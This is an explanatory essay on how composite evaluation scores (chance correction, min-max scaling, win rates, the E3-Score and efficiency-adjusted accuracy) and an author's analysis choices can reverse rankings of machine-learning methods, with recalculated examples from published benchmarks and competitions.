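Researchers can also test a new method on scores designed by other groups. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their method, Engram, on both ToW and an overall score like OpenUnlearning's. Engram had the best ToW on two image datasets. Its overall score was 0.818, and the paper reports that Engram trails AltPO, NPO and SimNPO on this score but needs far less computing.

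### Where zero is

Products and harmonic means are sensitive to where a component's zero lies. Many tests of utility are multiple-choice, and with four options, random guessing gets 25% right. An accuracy of 0.4 is therefore only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfection. Chance correction rescales accuracy to reflect this:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

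If utility in the invented example comes from such a test, A's 0.4 becomes 0.20 and B's 0.62 becomes 0.49. The product is now 0.20 for A and 0.31 for B, so B wins. The result changes because subtracting the chance level removes more than half of A's accuracy but less than half of B's. Any chance level above about 4% would put B ahead here.

A still has the higher arithmetic mean after the correction, by 0.60 to 0.56. Subtracting the same amount from every method doesn't change the order of the sums, and dividing by 0.75 only increases the weight of utility by a third.

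Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, built chance correction into S-Unlearning, which multiplies forgetting by corrected utility. The score is zero whenever utility is at or below chance, however much the model has forgotten. Atil and colleagues used it to rank their own methods for removing dangerous knowledge and toxic language against two existing methods, on four language models. Their methods scored highest in seven of the eight comparisons and got 0.00 in the other, the removal of dangerous knowledge from Llama3.1-8B.

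The correction is easy to defend, but S-Unlearning has another zero that is harder to interpret. The unmodified models score between 0.27 and 0.43 without having unlearned anything, because they never had perfect dangerous knowledge and weren't always toxic. Atil and colleagues' 0.45 for removing toxicity from Qwen2.5-7B is only 0.02 above the untouched model's 0.43. The useful comparison is with the untouched model, which their table includes.

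*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ETW and ranks it by another new score, the product of two losses, so zero is the best result instead of the worst. One loss measures how easily a statistical test can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one, and the other is the percentage of utility lost. The untouched model has lost no utility, so it gets a perfect 0.000 despite having forgotten nothing.

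If unlearning raises utility slightly, the score turns negative, and worse forgetting then improves it. This happened to a rival method, SCE, on Llama 2-7B. Its forgetting loss was 5.67, and anything above 1.3 counts as a failure, but utility rose by 2.1% and the product was −12.1. Koh and colleagues call this result misleading. They also limit both losses to exclude extreme cases when choosing each method's settings.

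They say that multiplying penalises a poor result on either component. That is true when scores are multiplied, but multiplying losses favours uneven results. Losses of 1 and 9 have a product of 9, while losses of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, so the uneven method wins even though its losses add up to 10 rather than 8. ETW has the best average product on two of the three models. On one of them, Llama 3.2-3B, adding the average losses would put the older method NPO ahead, with 4.37 against ETW's 4.96. The sum isn't neutral either, since it depends on the units of the two losses.

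### The E³-Score

Huang and colleagues designed the E³-Score of EffiReason-Bench to improve on ACU and AES. They object that ACU undervalues gains at high accuracy. Going from 90% to 95% correct halves the errors but raises ACU by less than 6%. They criticise AES for its hand-picked parameters and for using separate formulas for gains and losses in accuracy, which they say makes it discontinuous and unstable.

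The complaint about hand-picked parameters is fair, but AES is continuous. Its two branches give the same value when accuracy is unchanged, and only the slope changes there, from 3 to 5 with the original weights.

The E³-Score has a single formula, adapted from one that economists use to describe how far one input can replace another:

E³ = (w × a^ρ + (1 − w) × t^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here t is the original model's token count divided by the method's. The accuracy term, a, is a ratio of odds, where odds are correct answers per wrong answer. Accuracy has weight w, and ρ sets how far one term can make up for the other. With ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted arithmetic mean, near 0 it approaches a geometric mean, and at −1 it is a harmonic mean. Huang and colleagues use ρ = −1 and set w to the original model's accuracy.

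The choice between AES and E³ can reverse a result. Soft Thinking lets a model reason with blends of tokens, and TokenSkip removes the less informative tokens from its reasoning. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K maths problems, with AES recalculated from the printed accuracies and lengths using the original weights:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | AES | E³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
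| Ordinary reasoning | 90.60 | 292.86 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft Thinking | 90.67 | 287.09 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| TokenSkip | 88.63 | 214.91 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

AES ranks TokenSkip above Soft Thinking because TokenSkip saves 27% of the tokens and loses only 2.2% of the accuracy. The penalty for lost accuracy would have to rise from 5 to about 11 before Soft Thinking ranked higher. E³ ranks Soft Thinking higher, even though Soft Thinking saves only 2% of the tokens and gets only one more of the 1,319 problems right.

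This reversal comes from E³'s use of odds and the heavy weight it puts on accuracy. TokenSkip's accuracy falls by 2.2%, but its odds of a correct answer fall by 19%, from 9.6 to 7.8 correct answers per wrong one. If E³ used a ratio of accuracies instead of odds, both methods would score almost exactly 1.00, with TokenSkip very slightly ahead. E³ also sets the weight on accuracy equal to the original model's accuracy, 0.906, which leaves 0.094 for tokens. TokenSkip would score higher at any accuracy weight below about 0.50.

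The parameter ρ hardly matters for these two methods. Changing it from −1 to 1 raises TokenSkip's score only from 0.84 to 0.86. It matters much more for Chain-of-Draft, which prompts the model to keep each step very short. This cuts the average answer to 46 tokens, but the model gets only 64.8% of the problems right. Chain-of-Draft scores 0.21 with ρ = −1, the lowest of the six methods tested on this model, but would score 0.77 and come third with ρ = 1.

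Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the score can change with ρ, and the limit is looser for more lopsided methods. They don't prove a similar limit for w or for the choice of odds, which decided the order of TokenSkip and Soft Thinking.

So the smoother formula mostly moves the arbitrary choices elsewhere. Nobody can pick w to suit a favourite method, because the original model's accuracy determines it, and Huang and colleagues had no method of their own in the comparison. But the weights can still be bad, because the original model's accuracy is a poor guide to what a correct answer is worth.

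The rule gives its strangest results when the original model is weak. On LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the smallest Llama model gets 14.29% right, so the rule puts 86% of the weight on tokens. TokenSkip nearly doubles the accuracy to 27.19%, cuts the tokens by 43% and scores 1.81. Chain-of-Draft lowers the accuracy to 8.60%, cuts the tokens by 77% and scores 2.22, the highest of all the methods on that model. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right. AES uses hand-picked weights, but it ranks TokenSkip (3.14) above Chain-of-Draft (−1.22).

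## How can adding or dropping one baseline reverse the order of two other methods?

Scores built on min-max scaling, ranks or win rates depend on which other methods are in the table, so adding or dropping one method can reverse the order of two others. AES and the E³-Score compare each method with the original model, so dropping one method leaves every other score unchanged.

### Min-max scaling

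The formula for min-max scaling is:

scaled value = (value − lowest in the table) ÷ (highest in the table − lowest in the table)

For a cost, where less is better, the numerator is the highest value minus the method's own, so the cheapest method gets 1.

The invented methods A (84% accuracy at $12) and B (76% at $5) show the problem. If accuracy and cheapness have equal weight and the table contains only A and B, they tie. A third method can break the tie either way:

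| Methods in the table | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and a method with 60% accuracy at $12 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A, B and a method with 76% accuracy at $26 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Neither of the added methods is on the Pareto front, so nobody would have a reason to use them, but whether A or B wins depends on them.

The order can change even when the stated weights stay equal, because the scaling determines how much money a correct answer is worth. With only A and B in the table, the full range of accuracy (80 answers per thousand) counts as much as the full range of cost ($7), so a correct answer is worth 8.75 cents, exactly what each of A's extra correct answers costs. Adding the method with 60% accuracy widens the accuracy range to 240 answers and lowers that value to 2.9 cents. Adding the $26 method instead widens the cost range to $21 and raises the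 value to 26 cents.

Min-max scaling also stretches small gaps. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged from 87.84% for the neutral tone to 89.04% for the rude one, a difference of about seven questions. After scaling, the neutral tone scores 0, the rude tone scores 1, and the polite tone's 88.70% becomes 0.717.

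Accuracy ranged from 86.84% to 89.12% across ten runs with the same neutral prompt, a spread nearly twice the gap between the best and worst tones. Averages over ten runs are steadier than single runs, and Kumar and Dobariya found a statistically significant effect of tone on accuracy. But with equal weights, that seven-question gap counts as much as the difference between 223 and 291 tokens per answer.

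The rude tone was both the most accurate and the shortest on GPT-4o, so it wins there with any weight. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the choice of tones matters. This is a recalculation of Kumar and Dobariya's utility score from their printed averages, with equal weights for accuracy and tokens:

| Tone | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Score with all seven tones | Score without the neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
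| Neutral | 90.12 | 800 | 0.83 | – |
| Rude | 87.65 | 725 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sycophantic | 89.21 | 928 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Dropping the neutral tone moves the sycophantic tone ahead of the rude one. The neutral tone had the highest accuracy, so removing it shrinks the accuracy range from 2.47 points to 1.56. In the composite score, one point of accuracy then offsets 139 tokens instead of 88. The sycophantic tone uses about 130 more tokens than the rude tone for each extra point of accuracy, so it ranks below the rude tone when the neutral tone is included and above it when the neutral tone is dropped.

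Kumar and Dobariya recomputed their scores with different weights, which is good practice. But they kept the same set of tones, so this doesn't test whether adding or dropping one tone would reverse the order of two others.

A very poor result has the opposite effect and squeezes the other scores together. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, ranked ten language models by how well they built predictive models for four data-science competitions. The best model in each setting gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In a competition to predict which customers would leave a bank, with a 20-minute limit, the best median result was 0.928 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the worst was 0.813. Because of that low result, any model above 0.92 gets a scaled score of at least 0.93, so the good models' scaled scores differ very little.

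Pinchuk points out that the scores depend on the observed range and also publishes rank-based versions. The winner, MiniMax-M2.1, came first in all four competitions.

### Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy

*Shorter but not Worse* contains a clear example of rank reversal in an author-made score. The paper describes how its authors trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason more briefly by keeping fairly easy problems in the training data. They trained it in two stages and compared both versions with four other models on six benchmarks. Their score, Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy (EAA), is:

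EAA = accuracy × e^(−γ × scaled length)

The score uses min-max scaling of answer lengths on each benchmark and a penalty, γ, of 3. The model with the shortest answers therefore keeps its full accuracy as its score, while the one with the longest keeps only 5% of its accuracy. *Shorter but not Worse* says that a higher γ means a stronger preference for short answers, but gives no reason for choosing 3.

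EAA penalises long answers heavily. On AIME25, a set of 30 problems from a US maths competition, Qwen3-30B solved 86.67% with an average of 17,888 tokens. The paper's Stage 2 model, which is smaller, solved 70.00% with an average of 9,368. Its answers were the shortest in the table, so its EAA equals its accuracy, 70.00. Qwen3-30B's EAA is 9.79, although it solved five more problems. Dividing accuracy by tokens would also have put Stage 2 ahead, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 7.

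The penalty for each extra token also varies greatly between benchmarks. On GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Stage 1 model had the longest answers (2,124 tokens) and Qwen3-30B the shortest (1,373). Their accuracies were almost the same, at 89.24% and 90.29%, but their scores were 4.44 and 90.29, because the 751 extra tokens reduced Stage 1's score by 95%. On Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of olympiad problems, average lengths range from 11,612 to 29,642 tokens, and 751 extra tokens would reduce a model's score by about 12%.

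Averaged over the six benchmarks, Stage 1 scores 31.48 and Qwen3-30B scores 29.25. This order depends on a third model, SmolLM3-3B, whose own average is only 17.55. SmolLM3-3B has the longest answers on two benchmarks, so its lengths set the top of the scale there. One is IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas. SmolLM3-3B averages 5,521 tokens on it, and the next longest average is 2,409. These are the steps for Stage 1, which averages 2,013 tokens there with an accuracy of 39.91%:

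- With SmolLM3-3B in the table, the scaled length is (2,013 − 1,179) ÷ (5,521 − 1,179) = 0.192, and the score is 39.91 × e^(−3 × 0.192) = 22.43.
- Without SmolLM3-3B, the scaled length is (2,013 − 1,179) ÷ (2,409 − 1,179) = 0.678, and the score is 39.91 × e^(−3 × 0.678) = 5.22.

Qwen3-30B has the shortest answers on IFEval, with 1,179 tokens, so it keeps its full 41.35 in both cases. The other affected benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the change is small. The "without" columns in this table are recalculations from the printed accuracies and lengths:

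| Benchmark | Stage 1, with SmolLM3-3B | Stage 1, without | Qwen3-30B, with SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-30B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 31.22 | 30.51 | 25.26 | 24.43 |
| AIME25 | 43.73 | 43.73 | 9.79 | 9.79 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 31.54 | 31.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| GSM-Plus | 4.44 | 4.44 | 90.29 | 90.29 |
| IFEval | 22.43 | 5.22 | 41.35 | 41.35 |
| MATH-500 | 55.51 | 55.51 | 8.15 | 8.15 |
| **Average** | **31.48** | **28.49** | **29.25** | **29.11** |

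Without SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-30B leads Stage 1 by 29.11 to 28.49. The reversal also depends on the penalty. If γ were 1 instead of 3, Stage 1 would stay ahead without SmolLM3-3B, by 45.1 to 44.9.

Of the other four models, SmolLM3-3B is the only one whose removal reverses this pair. Dropping Phi-4-mini-reasoning changes nothing, because it never has the shortest or the longest answers. Dropping the original Qwen model leaves Stage 1 ahead by 29.6 to 27.7. Dropping Stage 2 raises Stage 1's average to 46.9 and Qwen3-30B's to 33.1. Including Stage 2, the authors' own better model, therefore lowers Stage 1's average by about 15 points, so they don't seem to have picked the rows to favor Stage 1.

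The reversal doesn't affect the paper's main result either. Stage 2 leads with an average EAA of 52.86, and would still lead with 50.0 if SmolLM3-3B were dropped. It also has the highest plain average accuracy, at 68.55% to Qwen3-30B's 65.82%, and the shortest answers on average. The accuracy lead depends on one benchmark, Omni-MATH-Hard, where Qwen3-30B gets only 8.09%, while Stage 2 gets 47.40% and even SmolLM3-3B gets 35.26%. Qwen3-30B is more accurate than Stage 2 on the other five benchmarks.

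### Win rates and mean ranks

Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so they have no range for a baseline to stretch, but they still depend on which other methods are in the table.

Suppose that A beats B on two of three tasks. With no other methods, A's win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. Two weaker methods, C and D, then join the table:

| Task | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
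| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |

A wins all its comparisons on the first two tasks and none on the third, so its win rate is still 2/3. B now wins two of three comparisons on each of the first two tasks and all three on the third. Its win rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 7/9, so B overtakes A. With C but not D, A and B would have tied at 2/3.

Win rates lack a property that economists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the order of A and B depends only on the results of A and B. Mean ranks lack it too, and they give the same order as win rates if no methods tie on any task.

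*Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024) constructs an extreme case for optimization algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function. Algorithm A scores 1 on 100 problems and 99 on another 400, and lower is better. Algorithm B scores 99 on the first 100 and 98 on the other 400. When the only other algorithm is worse than both, A's mean rank is 1.8 and B's is 1.2, so B ranks ahead. The paper then adds 97 algorithms that all rank between A and B on the first 100 problems and beat both on the other 400. The mean ranks become 79.4 for A and 98.2 for B, so A ranks ahead.

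Both results are statistically significant. The Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, has the same problem. Its estimate of the probability that A beats B rises from 20% to 99.9%.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili had raised the same objection in 2016, in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* Machine-learning researchers often use such tests to decide whether two algorithms differ. Benavoli and colleagues showed that the difference between two algorithms can be significant in one pool of algorithms and not in another. They recommended tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

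The extra algorithms in Jing and Liu's example may not be irrelevant. B beats A by one point on 400 problems, and A beats B by 98 points on 100 problems. A also has the better average raw score, so the larger table arguably gives the better ranking. Mean ranks reflect the size of A's wins only when enough other algorithms score between A and B, which is a reason to compare the sizes directly where they are comparable. The example does little to justify using mean ranks in a small table, where a few baselines may happen to fall between A's and B's scores on some problems and not on others.

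Reversals are also common with real results. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, took the leaderboards of two language benchmarks, GLUE with 30 systems and SuperGLUE with 22. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing ranking. They repeated this 50 times for each of several rules:

| Rule | What it counts | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
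|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average score over all tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten on most tasks, minus rivals lost to | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Plurality | Tasks on which a system comes first | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | Rivals beaten on each task, added up | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Borda rule orders systems the same way as a win rate if there are no ties. Adding a system never changes how the plain mean orders the others, because it does not affect their averages.

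Rofin and colleagues argue for voting rules on other grounds. A mean treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other, and it lets a very high score on one task make up for low scores elsewhere. Replacing the mean with a voting rule moves the human baseline up the GLUE ranking by as many as 13 places.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

No voting rule can fix this completely. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining several rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. With methods as the candidates and tasks as the voters, the conditions are:

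- The rule gives a consistent overall ranking for any possible set of task rankings.
- If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on which of them ranks higher on each task.
- No single task dictates the overall ranking whatever happens on the others.

Win rates break the third condition. A simple majority rule, which ranks A above B if A wins on most tasks, meets the third condition but breaks the first, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, which leaves no overall ranking. The Copeland rule turns such results into a ranking by counting how many other systems each system beats, but the order of A and B then depends on the other systems again. This is why some rankings changed under Copeland in Rofin and colleagues' test.

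The theorem implies that any rule that meets the other conditions will produce a reversal for some set of results, though not necessarily in every table. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when benchmark results allow a rule to meet all the conditions except the requirement that it work for every possible set of rankings.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because it covers only rules that use rankings. A plain average of accuracies uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and it can meet the theorem's other conditions without any reversals. But it treats a point on one task as worth a point on another. That may be acceptable for two sets of maths problems, but accuracy and token counts have no common unit. The reversal in the EAA table comes from letting the baselines set the ends of the scale, not from Arrow's theorem. Designers of a score can avoid setting the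 scale this way.

### HELM's change of rule

HELM, a set of leaderboards run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has tried both approaches. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) ranked models by their mean win rate because the tasks used different metrics, and they considered averaging these "dubious semantically". They acknowledged that a win rate means nothing by itself and depends on the full set of models.

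Stanford CRFM switched from win rate to a mean score in March 2025 with a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because, it said, win rate depends on which models are compared and tiny differences in score can swap ranks. Four of the five tests already produced accuracies. The fifth, WildBench, grades conversations from 1 to 10, so CRFM rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in min-max scaling, but the endpoints come from the grading scale, so they stay fixed when a model is added or removed.

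A high score on one test can decide a ranking based on the mean. In the initial ranking of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.674, mainly because of its high score on a set of olympiad maths problems. Claude was the best model on two of the other four tests, and Gemini on none. HELM will probably keep the mean, since it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.

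### Win rates are harder to cheat in another way

HELM's designers didn't mention one good argument for win rates. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied developers who train a model on the test data to reach the top of a leaderboard. They treated this as bribery in an election, where each task is a voter and training on a task buys its vote. They calculated the smallest number of tasks each developer would have to train on to reach first place.

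They used two real sets of results. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models. The other set covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. These are the medians over all the models:

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 12 | 29 |
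| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A developer can cheat on a mean score by picking the tasks where the model is worst and gaining a lot on each. If the benchmark uses a win rate instead, even a huge gain on a task counts only for the other models it overtakes, so the developer of a typical model has to cheat on almost every task in BIG-Bench Hard.

These medians describe typical models, most of which are far from the top. The developers with the most to gain from cheating have models already close to first place, where the difference is smaller. Under the mean, 0.98% of models on BIG-Bench Hard could reach the top by training on five or fewer tasks, compared with 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under the majority rule, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, which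 makes cheating easier than it would be in practice.

Their calculations keep the list of models fixed. This is reasonable for a public leaderboard with thousands of entries, where one rival accounts for only 1/4,506 of a model's win rate. In a research paper that compares six methods, one rival accounts for a fifth, and the authors choose the rivals. A win rate therefore protects a large leaderboard well against training on the test data, but it gives little protection against a favourable choice of baselines in a small table.

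### Fixed reference points

Researchers can prevent rank reversal by taking the reference points from outside the list of competing methods. For accuracy, chance level and 100% are natural choices. For length, a fixed token budget would work. Single-cell biologists use control methods to set the ends of their scales.

*Shorter but not Worse* already contains a suitable budget, since its main comparison limits answers to 42,000 tokens. Recalculating EAA with 0 tokens and 42,000 tokens as the ends of the scale, and keeping the penalty of 3, gives these averages:

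| Model | EAA as printed | EAA with fixed ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 52.86 | 48.2 |
| Stage 1 | 31.48 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.25 | 42.6 |

These three scores stay the same whether or not SmolLM3-3B is in the table. They give the same order as the printed scores, but Stage 2's lead over Qwen3-30B shrinks from 23.6 points to 5.6. Most of the printed lead therefore came from stretching the differences in length.

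Even with a fixed reference, averaging ratios can make the ranking depend on which method is the reference. Fleming and Wallace explained this in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a 1986 article about comparing computer speeds, and the same problem arises with token counts. Suppose method A averages 100 tokens on an easy benchmark and 2,000 on a hard one, while method B averages 200 and 1,000. Relative to A, B uses 2 times the tokens on the easy benchmark and 0.5 times on the hard one, for a mean of 1.25, so A appears to use fewer tokens. Relative to B, A also has a mean of 1.25, so B appears to use fewer.

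Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for such ratios because it gives the same order with any reference. Here it gives a tie, but that may not be what a user needs to know. Someone with equal numbers of easy and hard questions would use 43% fewer tokens with B.

A score with fixed ends still involves a value judgement. In the EAA example, a higher token budget would make the same difference in length count for less. If the budget were high enough, Qwen3-30B would overtake Stage 1, because its plain accuracy is higher (65.82% against 63.94%). But the formula has to include the fixed budget, so readers can see it and try another.

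## How far can an author's choices move a ranking?

A researcher who ranks a new method with a composite score makes at least seven choices that can affect the order. For a paper on shortening reasoning, the options might look like this:

| Choice | Defensible options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Accuracy and tokens; accuracy, tokens and running time | 2 |
| Normalization | Ratio to the reference model; min-max scaling; fixed ends | 3 |
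| Weights | Accuracy counts 3, 5 or 10 times as much as cost | 3 |
| Formula | Arithmetic mean; harmonic mean | 2 |
| Datasets | All six benchmarks; only the maths ones; only the hardest three | 3 |
| Baselines | With or without the weakest one | 2 |
| Failed runs | Count them as wrong; leave them out | 2 |

Multiplying the options gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 ways to compute the ranking.

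The last row, on how to count failed runs, can matter as much as the others. A run fails when, for example, a model reaches its token limit before it gives an answer. Suppose a method gets 81 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and runs out of tokens on the other 10. Its accuracy is 81% if the unfinished answers count as wrong and 90% if the researcher leaves them out. A rival that finishes every answer and gets 85 right ranks higher only if unfinished answers count as wrong.

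Many of the 432 combinations will give the same ranking, and a few make little sense. For example, combining min-max scaling with a harmonic mean gives a score of zero to any method that is worst on one component. The choices matter most when no method is both the most accurate and the one that uses the fewest resources, or when the methods are close together.

### Why choosing afterwards inflates a claim

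Suppose six methods are equally good, so that each has a 17% chance of ranking first on any one score. If the developers of one method compute four independent scores and report the most favourable, their chance of being able to report a first place rises to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. Scores computed from the same results are not independent, so the real chance would be between 17% and 52%. The developers would also overstate their method's lead, because they would be reporting the largest of several.

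Choosing which datasets to report can make even a worthless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying measurements taken over time, introduces a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series before making the ordinary comparison. The paper shows twenty datasets, which its authors picked because the method beats the ordinary comparison on all of them. Results on the full archive show that deleting a quarter of the data is a bad idea.

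An author's choices can move a ranking even if the author never deliberately searches for a favorable score. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that researchers who run only one analysis can still have a multiple-comparisons problem if different data would have led them to a different analysis. In a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman describes a researcher who notices a pattern among men but not women, tests only that pattern, and truthfully says they tried no others.

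Suppose the developers of a hypothetical method B see that it halves the cost and loses 5% of the accuracy, and an accuracy weight of 5 seems sensible to them. If B had turned out accurate but expensive, a weight of 10 might have seemed just as sensible. They compute only one score either way, but choosing the weight after seeing the results gives B a better chance of winning than fixing it in advance would.

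### 288 rankings of the same 13 methods

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, counted the possible rankings in a real comparison. They took a neutral benchmark of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, which two of them had helped to run, and varied four choices:

- **Datasets (9 options):** all 18 datasets, or one of eight subgroups, such as those with few patients or those with many.
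- **Performance measure (2 options):** the integrated Brier score, which also checks whether the predicted probabilities are right, or the C-index, which only checks whether the patients are in the right order of risk.
- **Failed runs (4 options):** for example, replacing a missing result with the average of the method's other runs, or with the result of random guessing.
- **Aggregation over datasets (4 options):** the mean, the median, the mean rank or the number of first places.

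That makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four others placed no higher than second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, reached third place even though it ignores all information about individual patients. Ten methods came last, or tied for last, in at least one ranking.

The choice of performance measure and datasets affected the rankings most, and the handling of failed runs affected them least. The aggregation method usually made only a moderate difference, although switching from the mean to the median changed the rankings more than any other single switch. Rankings based on fewer datasets varied more.

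An honest researcher is unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. For each method, they started from the original study's choices and went through the four decisions in turn, each time keeping the option that ranked the method highest. Eleven of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank or one place below it, mostly with only one or two choices changed.

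These figures, like those from the other studies that recomputed rankings, show how far an author's choices could move a ranking, but not how far they do in practice. Nießl and colleagues also point out that many of the differences between the 13 methods were small, which makes it easy for methods to change places.

They used one performance measure at a time, so they had no weights to set. If researchers could also combine the two measures using any of three weights, the count would rise from 288 to 720.

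The choice of datasets alone can change which method ranks first. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods by a single error measure and varied only the datasets. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could reach the top three if the datasets were chosen to favor them. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%.

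### Competitions in medical imaging

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) recomputed the rankings for 56 tasks from competitions held in 2015. In each task, teams submitted algorithms that outline an organ or other structure in a medical image. One common measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between the algorithm's outline and the reference outline. A variant ignores the largest 5% of gaps. In one task, switching to the variant moved an algorithm from last of ten to first.

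Rankings also depended on the test data. Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled each task's test cases 1,000 times. On the most widely used measure, which is based on overlap, the winner's place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. Where several experts had drawn reference outlines, replacing one expert's with another's changed the ranking in 15% of comparisons on the overlap measure and 46% on the Hausdorff distance.

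Failed runs mattered more here than in Nießl and colleagues' study because the organizers of several competitions ignored missing results when averaging scores. Under that rule, a team can raise its average by not submitting its worst cases. Among 419 algorithms that didn't win, 25% would have come first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. The organizers of most competitions didn't report how they handled missing results.

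### A competition decided by 0.227 points

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, did the same kind of check on a composite score. Their competition tested AI agents on industrial maintenance, such as finding out which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. It had one track for planning the work and another for carrying it out. Of 149 registered teams, 11 completed both tracks and got a final rank. The score had two levels:

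track score = 0.6 × public result + 0.3 × hidden result + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning score + 0.6 × execution score

The public result comes from 11 scenarios that teams could use for feedback while developing their agents, and the hidden result comes from 11 new ones. Both results run from 0 to 100. T-match, a measure of semantic similarity, runs from 0 to 1, and nobody rescaled it before adding it. Its weight is nominally 10%, but it never added more than 0.05 points to a track score.

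Team C won by 0.227 points. These are the top two places under three versions of the score:

| Version | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Team C | Team A | 0.227 |
| Equal weights for the two tracks | Team A | Team C | 0.398 |
| t-match rescaled to 0–100 | Team A | Team C | 0.126 |

Team A was better at planning and Team C at execution. Based on the printed track scores, the two tie when execution has a weight of about 0.56, and Team C leads at any higher weight. The organisers chose 0.6 because they considered execution harder and more relevant to real use. That is a good reason to give execution more than half the weight, but it also supports a weight of 0.55, which would have made Team A the winner.

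Patel and colleagues then tried 80 combinations of the execution weight and the scale of t-match. Team C came first in 44% of them. To compare the whole rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of teams:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. The average tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Eleven teams make 55 pairs, so on average about 44 pairs kept their order and 11 switched.

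Tau can stay high even when the winner changes, since swapping only the first and second teams would lower it from 1 to 0.96. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), which tests ratings of navigation and timing systems, warns that tau understates changes concentrated in a few positions, and reports each system's range of ranks alongside tau.

The 44% figure comes from 80 combinations in which the execution weight ran from 0 to 1. Few people would call the two extremes reasonable alternatives, because each ignores one track completely, and a narrower range would give a different percentage. The scale of t-match affected the rankings more than the execution weight did, so an unnoticed normalization mistake mattered more than a weight the organisers had considered and explained.

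The winner would have been in doubt even with a perfect formula. Each of the 11 scenarios is marked pass or fail, so each is worth about 9 points in its part of the score. Passing one more scenario in the hidden planning test, the part with the least influence, adds about 1.1 points to the final score, nearly five times Team C's lead.

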